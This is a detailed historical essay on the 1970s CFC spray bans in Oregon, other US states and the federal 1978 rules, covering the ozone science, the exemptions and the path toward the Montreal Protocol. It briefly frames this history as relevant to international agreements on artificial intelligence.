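# National bans on CFC aerosols before the Montreal Protocol, and what they show about moving from unilateral action to a treaty

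## CFCs, the ozone layer and the state of the science from 1974 to 1985

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that were once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and industrial solvents. In the upper atmosphere they break apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that keeps most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation from reaching the ground. Between 1975 and 1980, Oregon, the United States, Sweden, Norway and Canada moved to ban most spray cans that used CFCs as a propellant, the gas that pushes the contents out. International talks then stalled for several years, and no treaty limited CFCs until governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. This history is also relevant to the current question of whether national limits on artificial intelligence could lead to an international agreement.

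The governments that banned CFC sprays acted on a prediction from chemistry that the ozone layer would thin. They had not observed any thinning. While they and their trading partners were deciding what to do, the predicted loss more than doubled and then fell by more than half.

### What CFCs are and how they reach the air

A CFC molecule consists of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and sometimes hydrogen. Two compounds, CFC-11 (CFCl₃) and CFC-12 (CF₂Cl₂), made up most of world production. They were commercially useful because they are almost inert and don't burn, corrode metal or poison people.

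Nangle (1989) traces how the uses of CFCs multiplied in *Stratospheric Ozone*, a law review article on American CFC rules. CFCs made refrigerators more efficient. During the Second World War, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found that insecticide worked much better as a fine mist, and makers of personal-care products later built large markets for sprays based on the same idea. In the 1960s manufacturers began using CFC-11 to blow plastic foam and CFC-12 to cool cars. Electronics firms later adopted CFC-113 as a solvent.

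*Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the US interagency Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, put 1973 production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 outside the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe at 1.7 billion pounds, or about 770 kilotonnes (kt, thousands of metric tonnes). Production had grown 11 per cent in a year, and the United States accounted for about half of the total.

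Nearly all of this gas ends up in the air, but how soon depends on the product. A spray can releases its CFC immediately when someone uses it. A refrigerator keeps the gas in a closed circuit, from which it escapes through leaks, during recharging, or when the machine is scrapped. Foam also retains some of its gas. A ban on CFC sprays therefore cuts emissions about as fast as people use up their existing cans, whereas installed refrigerators keep leaking for years after refrigerant production stops.

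### The Molina and Rowland hypothesis

Scientists had begun to worry about the ozone layer before anyone suspected CFCs. In 1970 and 1971 Paul Crutzen and Harold Johnston showed that nitrogen oxides, including those in the exhaust of planned supersonic aircraft, could destroy ozone. In 1972 DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs as Freon, invited other manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reprints the invitation, which raised the possibility that the gases were accumulating in the atmosphere.

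Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published an answer in *Nature* in June 1974. They began with the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain and other natural removal processes, called sinks, can clear many pollutants in about a week. CFCs have no significant sink there. Government and industry scientists spent years looking for one and found that the oceans, soil, groundwater and polar ice held insignificant amounts. The inertness that made CFCs useful also lets them stay in the air for up to 120 years, as Nangle notes.

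Because nothing removes them first, CFCs slowly rise into the stratosphere, which begins between 8 and 16 km above sea level, depending on latitude. Air there mixes slowly because warmer layers lie above cooler ones. Once a CFC molecule has risen above much of the ozone, ultraviolet radiation that the ozone would otherwise have absorbed breaks the molecule apart and frees a chlorine atom.

What the chlorine does next is the centre of the hypothesis. Cicerone, in *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, an appendix to a 1982 report of the US National Academy of Sciences, sets out the cycle:

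- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- O₃ + ultraviolet light → O₂ + O
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the three reactions turn two molecules of ozone (O₃) into three of ordinary oxygen (O₂). The chlorine atom acts as a catalyst, coming out unchanged and able to react again. It may repeat the cycle as many as 10,000 times before some other reaction removes it. This explains how a gas present at parts per billion can control the amount of ozone, which is present at ten parts per million. The federal task force estimated that chlorine was three times as effective, molecule for molecule, at destroying ozone as the nitrogen oxides that had caused the alarm over aircraft.

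At sea-level pressure, all the ozone in the stratosphere would form a layer only about 3 mm thick. Losing ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation reach the surface, which causes more skin cancer and cataracts and probably damages crops and marine life. Nangle cites an estimate that a 1 per cent loss of ozone lets through 2 per cent more damaging radiation, which raises the rate of human skin cancer by 4 per cent. Other estimates of the increase in cancers go up to 8 per cent.

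Because CFCs reach the stratosphere slowly, the task force calculated that even if all releases stopped at once, ozone would keep falling for about a decade and then take as much as a century or more to recover. Waiting to observe a loss before acting would therefore lead to a larger one.

### Why a release anywhere matters everywhere

CFC molecules last for decades, so winds can carry them around the globe before they break down. A can of deodorant emptied in Portland adds to the same stock of chlorine as one emptied in Paris. Economists call a resource like the ozone layer a public good because nobody can exclude others from its protection, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection available to anyone else.

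Governments therefore have little incentive to ban CFC sprays on their own. A country that does so bears the burden of its ban, while most of the benefit goes to people abroad, and it benefits from other countries' bans whether or not it has its own. Even if the United States, the largest user, had given up CFCs completely in 1973, roughly half of the world's releases would have continued. American officials knew this. *Fluorocarbons*, the environmental impact statement by Hoffmann and Klauder that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in February 1978, treated CFC release as a global problem and examined the American share of it.

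The harm was global but uneven. According to Albritton's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, scientists told the negotiators at Montreal that, if emissions were frozen, ozone loss after 75 years would be under 1 per cent at the equator, 4 per cent at 40° north and as much as 7 per cent at 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo. The rich northern countries that made and used most CFCs therefore had a considerable interest of their own in protecting the ozone layer. But these calculations date from the 1980s, so they can't explain why anyone acted in the 1970s.

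### How large a loss?

The Academy, a private body that advises the US government on science, estimated the eventual ozone loss four times. Each figure is a global average, through the whole depth of the atmosphere, for the loss that would remain once ozone settled at a stable level many decades later.

| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% (range 2–20%) | releases continue at the 1973 rate |
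| 1979 | 16.5% | releases continue at the 1977 rate |
| 1982 | "perhaps 6 percent" | Cicerone's appendix; releases continue at the 1975 rate |
| 1984 | 2–4% | the range that later histories usually quote |

*Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, in the magazine *Resources*, put the ozone loss behind the 1976 estimate at about 0.1 per cent a year at first, and 3.5 per cent after 50 years. The 1979 panel expected faster loss, with half of its 16.5 per cent occurring within 30 years, according to *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980). A British government report of the same period called such numbers of doubtful significance because ozone depletion was so poorly understood. The estimates then fell, and in October 1981 the chemical industry told the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) that new chemistry had cut the calculated loss from about 10 per cent to about 6 per cent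 in a single year. The National Research Council's *Causes and effects of changes in stratospheric ozone* (1984) was the Academy's last update before the treaty talks of 1985.

The swings in the estimates came from new laboratory measurements. Models of the stratosphere depend on the measured speeds of dozens of reactions, many of them involving short-lived molecules that are very hard to handle. Cicerone explained that chemists had revised these reaction rates and added a few missing compounds, but that the models had not changed conceptually since before the CFC problem came up. After 1979, for instance, new measurements showed that hydroxyl (OH), a fragment of water that helps to keep chlorine in its active form, disappears faster than chemists had thought. With less hydroxyl below 30 km, the models had less active chlorine and so predicted less damage to ozone. Cicerone expected the estimates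 to keep oscillating.

He had much less doubt about the mechanism. He wrote that chlorine was bound to attack ozone strongly at around 40 km, and that the open question was how far extra ozone lower down would make up for it. All the later figures, including the alarming 16.5 per cent, lie within the range of 2 to 20 per cent that the Academy gave at the start. A minister who followed only the central estimates would have thought that the problem had doubled and then mostly gone away, even though the estimates had stayed within the original margin of error.

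The estimates for 1976, 1979 and 1982 also assume constant releases, which made them look more reassuring than they were. Production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had grown by an average of 8.7 per cent a year from 1960 to 1974. Albritton reports that by 1987 modellers were giving negotiators projections for both constant and growing releases. With a freeze, the projected average ozone loss was no more than about 2 per cent over 75 years, while with growth of 3 per cent a year it reached about 10 per cent in less than 75 years.

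### Bans before any observed loss

The aerosol bans came before anyone had observed a loss of ozone due to CFCs, and no one could have expected to observe one by then. Ozone varies naturally by day, season, year and latitude, and the task force judged that the average would have to fall by 5 to 10 per cent, and stay down for several years, before scientists could attribute the change to human activity. Its best estimate of the loss so far was 0.5 to 1 per cent. The Academy's central figures from 1976 implied that the loss would still be too small to detect in the 2020s.

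The available ozone record did not strengthen the case for a ban. Ozone over the northern hemisphere seemed to have risen by 5 to 10 per cent between 1955 and 1970, then fallen by 1 or 2 per cent, and the task force attributed both changes mainly to natural causes. The European Commission, in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977), told member governments that no one had managed to measure a reduction due to CFCs, and that ozone at middle latitudes could vary by 25 per cent either way from day to day.

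By 1975, scientists had measured the other steps in the chain from CFC release to ozone loss. The amount of CFC in the air matched the amount released, as expected if nothing was removing the gas, and instruments had found CFC-11 in the stratosphere. Claims that ozone had actually declined came later and were disputed for years. The British Antarctic Survey reported the Antarctic ozone hole only in May 1985. According to Albritton, scientists still could not agree in September 1987 on what the ozone measurements showed.

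Governments therefore had to decide whether to act on a plausible prediction. In September 1976 the Academy's committee judged that some regulation of CFCs was almost certain to be necessary, but advised waiting up to two years for better data (*Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*, Physics Today). At 0.1 per cent of ozone a year, a short wait seemed to do little harm. The head of the FDA agreed that more research would help, but argued that most CFC sprays were conveniences whose benefit was too small to justify the risk in the meantime. Within a month of the Academy's report he announced that he would begin to phase them out. His argument depended on how little people would give up, not on whether the eventual loss was 7 per cent or some other figure in the range, and would have been much harder to make about refrigerators.

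### Chronology, 1974 to 1990

These dates follow Andersen and colleagues and NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology.

- **June 1974:** Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis.
- **June 1975:** Oregon becomes the first US state to ban CFC sprays.
- **September 1976:** The National Academy of Sciences supports the hypothesis and advises a delay before regulation.
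- **March 1977:** UNEP holds the first international meeting on ozone depletion.
- **October 1978:** The United States ban on CFCs in most sprays takes effect.
- **November 1979:** The Academy raises its estimate of eventual loss to 16.5 per cent.
- **March 1985:** Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which provides for research and later protocols but sets no limits on CFCs.
- **May 1985:** The British Antarctic Survey reports the ozone hole.
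- **16 September 1987:** Twenty-four countries and the European Commission sign the Montreal Protocol.
- **1990:** The Protocol's members add further chemicals and create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

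## Consumer pressure, company withdrawals and Oregon's 1975 ban

American sales of CFC sprays began to fall in 1975, about three years before the federal ban took effect. Shoppers and a few manufacturers acted first, and some state legislatures soon followed. The federal agencies spent 1975 and most of 1976 waiting for the National Academy of Sciences to report.

### Shoppers turn away from sprays

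After publishing in *Nature*, Molina and Rowland held a press conference with help from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and called for a boycott and a ban on CFC sprays sold for cosmetic use or convenience. In November 1974 the NRDC petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency for household goods, to ban the sprays immediately. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reported the petition alongside a Harvard forecast that the ozone layer would shrink by 10 per cent within 15 years. The Academy's 1976 estimate works out at less than 2 per cent over the same period, so the campaign began with a much more alarming figure than the one that later persuaded regulators.

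Aerosols also raised health concerns unrelated to ozone. A June 1975 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, describes a petition from another American group, the Center for Science in the Public Interest, for warnings on all aerosols because people were breathing in fine chemicals in small bathrooms. Americans were buying three billion cans a year.

Two bills on CFCs failed to pass Congress in 1974. Nangle credits consumers, who stopped buying sprays and sent Congress a great many letters, with starting the decline. It helped that sprays were easy to give up. Hair sprays, antiperspirants and deodorants accounted for 75 per cent of the CFCs and related gases released from American spray cans in 1973, according to Hoffmann and Klauder. Anyone worried about the ozone layer could buy a stick deodorant instead.

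Between 1974 and 1975 world use of CFCs fell by about 15 per cent. Resources attributed the fall to bad publicity and placed it entirely in the United States, but the American drop was too small to account for all of it. Hoffmann and Klauder give the same 15 per cent for world production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 and put the American drop at about 20 per cent. Since the United States had at most half the market, that drop explains at most 10 of the 15 percentage points. The country was also in recession until the spring of 1975, so consumer protest doesn't explain all of the lost sales there.

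The best-known figures for the decline come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) announced that releases from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds (about 232 kt) in 1973 to about 300 million (136 kt) in 1977. The EPA called these official statistics, but the 1977 figure is less certain than that suggests. Hoffmann and Klauder inferred that the total must be nearer 300 million than 511 million pounds because manufacturers had reported a 40 per cent drop in propellant sales over three years. The decline was a large loss of business for DuPont and the other American producers.

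The boycott's share of the drop is hard to isolate. Hoffmann and Klauder name public concern and industry's intensive 1977 advertising campaign for other kinds of dispenser as likely causes. By then companies also knew that a ban was coming, because the agencies had announced their plans in October 1976, and warning labels became compulsory on many CFC sprays during 1977. The fall in 1975 came before the campaign, the announcement and the labels, so it is much better evidence of what consumers did unprompted.

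### S.C. Johnson gives up CFCs

On 17 June 1975, Sam Johnson, chief executive of the household-products company S.C. Johnson, announced that the company had removed CFC propellants from its production lines. The decision applied worldwide. NJIT lists the company, then known as Johnson Wax, as the fifth-largest American maker of aerosols.

According to SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, the fullest account, Johnson bought full-page newspaper advertisements to explain the decision and promised a new label reading "Contains no freon or other fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer." The company stopped selling aerosols in several countries where it had no substitute ready and gave up an antiperspirant that led the British market. Other executives called Johnson irresponsible, and one shouted at a meeting that he would ruin the industry.

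This corporate history was written decades later and naturally emphasizes moral motives, but it also reports that the replacement gases, propane and isobutane, were among the cheapest available and that the switch eventually saved millions of dollars. The label probably helped too, since shoppers who saw it might wonder about every can without one. The main drawback of these hydrocarbons was their flammability, which gave some manufacturers a real reason to keep using CFCs.

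Johnson was not the only company to have acted by June. At a Nevada hearing that April, a DuPont witness said that some companies, such as Shaklee, had already dropped aerosols because of health hazards. More companies followed, and in October 1978 the EPA told consumers that they might not notice the ban, because many producers had already switched to other gases or mechanical pumps.

DuPont was preparing for a ban while arguing against one. In *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, a talk printed in the trade journal *Perfumer and Flavorist* in mid-1976, the DuPont chemist Richard Ward reported that the company had successfully formulated all the major aerosol products with two alternative propellants. He still saw no good reason to move away from CFC-11 and CFC-12 at that time.

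### The Oregon statute

Oregon passed its ban in the same month as Johnson's announcement. The bill's sponsor was a Clackamas County legislator, named in a local newspaper as Walt Browne. According to the Sandy Post's *Aerosol spray ban bill closer to enactment* (1975), a state senate committee approved the bill 4–0 in April, after three other members left the room when the motion came up. Robert O'Brien, a chemist at Portland State University, testified that there was "no question" that CFCs destroy ozone, though he couldn't say how much or how fast. Clark Hoffman, a DuPont chemist who appeared at the request of the Oregon Retail Council, asked the committee to wait for the evidence.

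The legislature set out its reasons in seven findings, which survive as Oregon Revised Statutes' *§ 468A.650* (2023). The first is careful: CFCs from sprays "may be destroying" the ozone layer. The next two concern ultraviolet light and the harm that more of it could do. Three more give numbers:

- production was growing by 10 per cent a year, which would remove 13 per cent of the ozone layer by 2014;
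- between 0.5 and 1 per cent had probably gone already;
- even an immediate halt to production would leave a loss of about 3.5 per cent by 1990.

The middle estimate matches that of the federal task force, which reported in the same month. The first was going out of date as the legislators voted, because production had stopped growing. The seventh finding, that inhaling aerosol sprays is a significant health hazard, is unrelated to ozone. It also fits poorly with the rest of the law, because the only product the law automatically exempts is a spray meant to be inhaled.

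Oregon Revised Statutes' *Section 468A.655* (2021) contains the ban. After 1 March 1977, nobody could sell a spray with a CFC propellant in Oregon, offer one for sale, or give one away as a sales inducement. The ban covers CFC-11, CFC-12 and any other saturated CFC "not containing hydrogen".

The phrase about hydrogen in Oregon's ban left DuPont's two trial propellants legal, because both contained hydrogen. Hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere can attack molecules that contain hydrogen, so much less of these compounds reaches the ozone layer.

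Asthma inhalers and sprays for other respiratory disorders were exempt from the start. To be exempt, any other medical spray needed a ruling from the State Board of Pharmacy that the spray was essential to its purpose. The section does not forbid anyone to own or use a can, and it does not cover refrigerators or foam. It also names no penalty or enforcing agency, so it is unclear how Oregon policed the ban. Sellers were responsible for complying, which helps to explain why retailers brought in a DuPont chemist to oppose the ban.

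### New York, Michigan and Minnesota

Three other states chose slower or more detailed designs.

| State | Warning label | Ban on sales | What brings the ban into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon (1975) | none | after 1 March 1977 | the date alone |
| New York (by mid-1976) | required | possible from 1 January 1978 | a finding of significant hazard |
| Michigan (1976) | state to write rules by 1 January 1978 | possible from 1 January 1979 | a finding of significant hazard |
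| Minnesota (1977) | from 31 October 1977, at wholesale | after 1 July 1979 | the date alone |

New York's conditional ban remains in the N.Y. Environmental Conservation Law's *Distribution and sale of products containing chlorofluorocarbon compounds* (2014). The state's commissioner had to be ready to limit or prohibit sales, but only after finding that they would create significant hazards to health or the environment. Michigan Compiled Laws' *Rules as to distribution or sale of certain aerosol spray cans* (1976) made a ban depend on much the same finding. Michigan Compiled Laws' *Rules as to labeling of certain aerosol spray cans* (1976) required labels, but the requirement would lapse once federal labels applied.

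New York's law put the burden of proof on the state, as industry wanted, a design that would suit a legislature wanting to look active without committing itself. In February 1978 Hoffmann and Klauder still listed only Oregon and Minnesota as having laws that banned sales, so New York had apparently not used its power on the first possible date.

Minnesota had more detailed exemptions. Laws of Minnesota's *Chapter 373* (1977) exempted CFCs for refrigeration equipment, five named medical products (among them inhalers and contraceptive foams), other medical uses under professional supervision, and the cleaning and repair of electronics. Breaking the law was a misdemeanor. The state's sales ban started almost nine months after the first stage of the federal ban, and Michigan's earliest date also fell after that stage. Of the four states, only Oregon clearly had a sales ban in force before the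 federal government acted.

### Why industry preferred Washington

At least 29 states considered CFC laws. A company that filled cans in one plant and shipped them across the country might have faced different deadlines, labels and lists of exempt products in each state. It could make separate versions, stop selling in some states, or reformulate all its aerosols to meet the strictest law.

Ward explained in 1976 that industry had opposed state legislation because, if action was needed, "a national or even an international approach is desirable". He added that only the federal government had the technical resources to judge the science. However, the federal bill that industry supported would have paid for more research and required a finding of probable harm before any restriction, rather than imposing a ban.

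The other argument against state bans was that one state's emissions were too small to matter. Nine days after the *Sandy Post* report, Hoffman opposed a Nevada bill against all aerosol containers. The Nevada Assembly's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record him telling members that their state released one-sixteenth of 1 per cent of the world's gases, so a local ban would have no effect. The manager of a filling plant in Sparks, with about 35 employees, expected the bill to close the plant. Freight companies, the Las Vegas Chamber of Commerce and air-conditioning contractors also objected, and Nevada did not adopt a ban.

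Hoffman's arithmetic was sound. Oregon had about 1 per cent of the American population, and American sprays accounted for about 30 per cent of world emissions, so Oregon's cans contributed perhaps 0.3 per cent. But the same argument could be made equally well for almost any jurisdiction. Ward applied it to the whole country, calculating that if the United States delayed action on aerosols until 1978, the extra ozone loss would have the same effect as moving eight miles nearer the equator.

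### Federal limits on stricter state laws

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, under which the EPA wrote its part of the aerosol ban, gave industry some of the uniformity it wanted. States could regulate a chemical freely until the EPA did so. After that, U.S. Code's *15 USC 2617*, as it then stood, allowed three kinds of state rule against the same risk: those identical to the federal rule, those based on another federal law such as the Clean Air Act, and those banning all use of the chemical in the state except in making other substances. For any other rule, a state had to ask the EPA for an exemption and show that the rule gave significantly more protection without unduly burdening interstate commerce.

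Nangle describes only the exemption test, which makes the Act sound more restrictive than it was. In practice, a state could copy the federal rules or ban the products outright, but it had little room to set its own deadlines or exemptions short of a ban. California copied the federal rules, and section 119150 of its Health and Safety Code repeats the federal dates of October 1978, December 1978 and April 1979.

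Oregon's law was harder to classify. Its section on sales did not exempt the electrical cleaning and aircraft maintenance sprays that the EPA allowed, but it prohibited sale rather than use, and it is arguable whether a ban on sales counted as a prohibition on use.

TSCA also doesn't apply to food, drugs or cosmetics, which the FDA regulated separately, so it limited what a state could do about oven cleaner but not about hair spray. By Nangle's figures, FDA-regulated products used about 80 per cent of the CFCs in aerosols.

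### Did the states bring about the federal rule?

The states acted first, but there is little evidence that they caused the federal rule. Federal work was under way before Oregon voted. The FDA asked for a lead agency to coordinate an environmental study in December 1974, and the task force began work in January 1975. After Oregon's ban passed, the FDA rejected an NRDC petition because it wanted to wait for the Academy, and the CPSC rejected one because it thought the evidence insufficient. In August 1976 Senator Bob Packwood of Oregon proposed a national ban that would start in 1978 unless the EPA found no significant risk. The Senate rejected it 64 to 28 (League of Conservation Voters, *Aerosol Sprays*, 1976).

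The agencies committed to a phase-out only after the Academy's report that September, and a joint announcement on the CPSC website describes the commitments as a response to that report. The FDA's final rule, preserved in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)* (2024), is based on the risk to health and the availability of alternatives. Its mention of a unified programme with uniform dates refers to coordination among federal agencies.

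Officials don't always record their political reasons, so the silence about the states isn't conclusive. Ward's talk is better evidence that the state laws mattered, because it shows manufacturers asking for a single authority as state bills multiplied. But they asked for a slower process with a higher bar. At most, the record shows that the states made industry more willing to let the federal government decide. Consumer alarm was probably behind much of this. Nangle credits it for the laws in Oregon and New York, and it also brought Congress a large volume of mail.

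In Minnesota, by contrast, federal policy influenced state law. The governor approved the state's law on 2 June 1977, three weeks after the FDA proposed the federal ban. The law required a warning on cans that matched, word for word, the one the FDA had already proposed. It also exempted sprays for fixing cell samples, which the FDA treated as an essential use in its proposal but not in its final rule.

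## The 1978 United States rule and its exemptions

On 17 March 1978 the FDA, the EPA and the CPSC published their final decisions on CFC sprays together in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal of rules. No agency had authority over every kind of spray can, so the decisions legally consisted of two bans and a warning label, although people usually speak of a single ban. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Library holds a copy of the documents, which include the agencies' replies to companies that wanted more time or an exemption.

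### Three agencies and their laws

The FDA was responsible for about 85 per cent of products with CFC propellants, according to the CPSC's May 1977 announcement of the proposed rules. It relied mainly on the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress wrote decades before anyone worried about the ozone layer. The Act forbids the sale of "adulterated" goods, such as contaminated food, and "misbranded" ones. The FDA declared that any food, drug, cosmetic or medical device with a CFC propellant was adulterated, misbranded or both. The commissioner maintained that the agency did not have to wait for actual injuries before it acted.

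The EPA used TSCA, which lets it restrict a chemical that poses an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. It had first proposed to stop companies from making CFCs for almost any spray, including those regulated by the FDA. Chemical companies objected that TSCA excludes products under the FDA, and the EPA largely gave way. But hair spray, which the FDA regulated, and oven cleaner, which it did not, used the same gas, so only the manufacturer's intended use determined which agency's rule applied. The EPA decided to presume that a batch of CFC fell under its own rule unless the manufacturer could clearly show that it was meant for a product under the FDA, in which case the FDA's rule applied.

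TSCA also excluded pesticides. The EPA reasoned that a CFC becomes part of a pesticide only when someone mixes it with the active ingredient, and that until then it is an ordinary industrial chemical. The agency could therefore use TSCA to stop companies from putting CFCs into insect sprays.

The CPSC, which was responsible for household cleaners and air fresheners, came close to issuing a third ban. After its earlier refusal, it granted a petition from the NRDC, reasoning that no safety standard for the cans themselves could protect the public. It reserved the right to stop if the EPA acted first, and in March 1978 it concluded that its own ban was unnecessary. It had already imposed a warning label, compulsory from 20 February 1978. The agencies hoped that labels would persuade shoppers to cut back in the months before the bans took effect.

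The agencies had to choose which gases to cover as well as which products. The options that Hoffmann and Klauder list range from warning labels alone to a ban on CFCs in every use, including refrigerators. The FDA and the EPA chose to cover all "fully halogenated" CFCs, meaning those without hydrogen, but only as propellants. Oregon had used the same chemical definition three years earlier.

### The timetable

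| Date | What had to stop | Whose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 1978 | making CFCs for use as propellants | EPA |
| 15 December 1978 | making or filling sprays with CFC propellants | EPA and FDA |
| 15 April 1979 | sending finished CFC sprays into interstate commerce for the first time | FDA |

No product was subject to all three steps, although the EPA announced them to the public as one timetable for all sprays. A chemical company could legally make propellant in November 1978 if it could prove that the propellant was for hair spray, and a manufacturer could legally ship oven cleaner in May 1979 if it had filled the cans by the previous December. The EPA had planned to restrict shipments of finished cans as well, but decided that controls on the gas and on filling would be enough. It was probably right, because nobody could legally add to the stock after December. Neither agency recalled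 anything, and shops could sell what they had until it ran out.

To check compliance, the EPA required CFC manufacturers to obtain a signed statement from every customer giving the purpose of the purchase. Companies that still made or used propellant for permitted sprays had to file annual reports in 1980, 1981 and 1982.

The EPA banned imports of CFCs for use as propellants, in bulk or in cans, from 15 December 1978. It reasoned that foreign factories could otherwise mass-produce the sprays that American ones could no longer make, and the rule would be meaningless. It also forbade American companies to fill cans with CFC propellants for export, because CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone over the United States.

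The 1978 rule did not stop American companies from exporting CFCs in bulk to foreign companies that filled spray cans. The EPA thought this trade was very small and said it would act if the quantities grew. One commenter wanted the FDA to stop the overseas subsidiaries of American corporations from making and selling CFCs for aerosols, but the FDA replied that it had no power to do so. An American producer that lost its propellant business at home could therefore still look for customers in countries without a ban.

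Many commenters on the proposal wanted the agencies to wait. The American Chemical Society complained that no earlier regulation had rested on an "unverified scientific projection" and called this a very dangerous precedent. A major CFC manufacturer asked for the delay of up to two years that the Academy had suggested.

The commissioner's best answer to the manufacturer was that the FDA's deadlines fell after the Academy's two years had run out, which would give companies notice and scientists time for research. He would suspend or withdraw the ban if the research showed it was unwarranted. So far the research had strengthened the case for it. A 1977 NASA assessment put the eventual ozone loss at 10.8 to 16.5 per cent, well above the Academy's central figure of the year before.

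### The test for an essential use

Both agencies allowed CFC propellants in products they judged essential. A company seeking an exemption from the FDA had to file a petition and show that:

1. there was no technically feasible alternative to the CFC in that product;
2. the product gave a substantial benefit to health, the environment or the public that people could not get without the CFC; and
3. the product released no significant amount of CFC, or the consequences of a refusal justified the release.

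The FDA exempted inhalers for ergotamine, a migraine drug, after a company asked for them to be added to the list while the rule was still in draft. The company argued that nothing else could propel a measured dose. It submitted data showing that the inhaled drug worked as fast as an injection into muscle, and pointed out that a patient with nausea may be unable to keep a tablet down. The inhaler also released little propellant, since the whole container weighed 7 grams and had a valve that let out a small amount at a time. The commissioner agreed that no other self-treatment offered migraine patients the same benefit.

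Cytology fixative, which laboratories use to preserve cell samples for cancer diagnosis, did not qualify for an exemption. The FDA had treated the spray as essential in its 1977 proposal, but later found that a pump bottle or a dropper would apply the liquid satisfactorily, so the product failed the first step of the exemption review. Nobody disputed that cancer tests were valuable, but the company needed to show that the CFC was essential to the product, which is much harder to show than the product's value to patients.

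Most other requests failed for the same reason. One company sold an aerosol shampoo for hospital patients who could not wash their own hair, and submitted a survey showing that nurses preferred it. The FDA replied that a hand pump could deliver the same starch. The makers of a lidocaine spray for numbing the gums and mouth had a better case, because too large a dose could be dangerous and a metered can prevented that. But they had not explained why a dentist could not use an injection or a cotton swab, so the commissioner rejected their request and invited them to petition again.

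By the time the rule was final, the FDA had five exemptions, all medical:

- steroid sprays for the nose, in metered doses;
- steroid inhalers, in metered doses;
- inhalers that open the airways, such as those for asthma;
- contraceptive foams;
- ergotamine inhalers.

The list later grew. According to the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the FDA by then recognized 12 essential medical uses, including an antibiotic powder and certain anaesthetics for mucous membranes. In 1978 it had rejected two products that sound very similar to these, a powdered wound dressing and the lidocaine spray, so a refusal was not necessarily final.

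The EPA worked from four criteria of its own: whether alternatives existed, how much the product mattered to the economy, how much it mattered to health and the environment, and what its loss would do to the quality of life. As the EPA later explained, a product with an available alternative lost at once, and the other three criteria never came into play. The absence of an alternative was not enough either, because the product also had to be of real importance to society. The agency exempted seven groups of products:

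- warning devices that release a strong smell, for use in mines;
- sprays that keep plastic and rubber from sticking to moulds;
- some flying-insect sprays for aircraft and for commercial places that handle food;
- diamond-grit spray;
- cleaners, lubricants and coatings for electrical and electronic equipment, if not sold to consumers;
- products needed to maintain and operate aircraft safely;
- uses essential to military readiness.

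The entries for electronics and aircraft are much broader than the rest. The EPA admitted that it lacked the information to tell which of these industries' products were essential, so it exempted them all for the time being. A small maker of medical sprays, by contrast, had to justify each product individually. The military exemption depended on a separate agreement in which the Department of Defense promised to switch to alternatives wherever they existed.

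### What counted as a propellant

Both bans applied to CFCs only as propellants. The EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) notes that companies could still use them in sprays as solvents and active ingredients. CFCs used in these ways also escape into the air and damage the ozone layer.

The FDA defined a propellant as a liquefied or compressed gas used "in whole or in part" to expel some other liquid or solid from a container. This definition determined which of the sprays that doctors and athletes used to chill sore muscles were banned. Three of the sprays the FDA considered were pure CFC. Because the cans held nothing else to expel, the gas was not a propellant and the ban did not apply. Another spray contained two CFCs along with menthol, camphor and other ingredients. Its CFCs cooled the skin but also expelled the menthol,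 so the product was illegal. The commissioner feared that if he excused every gas with a second function, many manufacturers would claim that theirs had one too.

The FDA's draft rule covered only a gas that expelled material from its own container. After a company described an atomizer that used CFC from one container to blow anaesthetic out of another, the FDA widened the definition in the final rule to include a gas that expelled material from a separate container.

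The EPA's definition was a little looser. It covered a gas whose purpose was to expel a different material, without the words "in whole or in part". In the agency's example, CFC-12 pushes CFC-113, a solvent, out of a can. Only the CFC-12 came under the ban, so a manufacturer could replace it with another gas and keep selling the CFC-113.

The 1978 ban did not cover two novelty products, string confetti and noise horns, even though hospitals could not buy CFC shampoo for their patients. String confetti, better known as Silly String, is a plastic resin that CFC-12 blew into foam and propelled from the can. The EPA explains that the ban did not apply to it because the CFC was also an active ingredient. The FDA's wording would probably have made it illegal. Noise horns, which boaters and sports fans use, also stayed on sale because they contained only CFC and expelled nothing else.

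In the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, Congress banned both products by name, along with CFC cleaning fluids for noncommercial electronic and photographic equipment, and told the EPA to identify other nonessential products. The EPA's rule of January 1993 dropped the earlier distinction based on the CFC's function and banned the sale of every aerosol or pressurized dispenser that contained a CFC, apart from a list of exceptions. The ban took effect on 16 February 1993 for the products Congress had named and on 17 January 1994 for the others.

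The exceptions included medical products, mould-release sprays, a spray for preserving documents and a red-pepper spray for repelling bears. Electronics cleaners could still contain CFCs, but no longer as a propellant.

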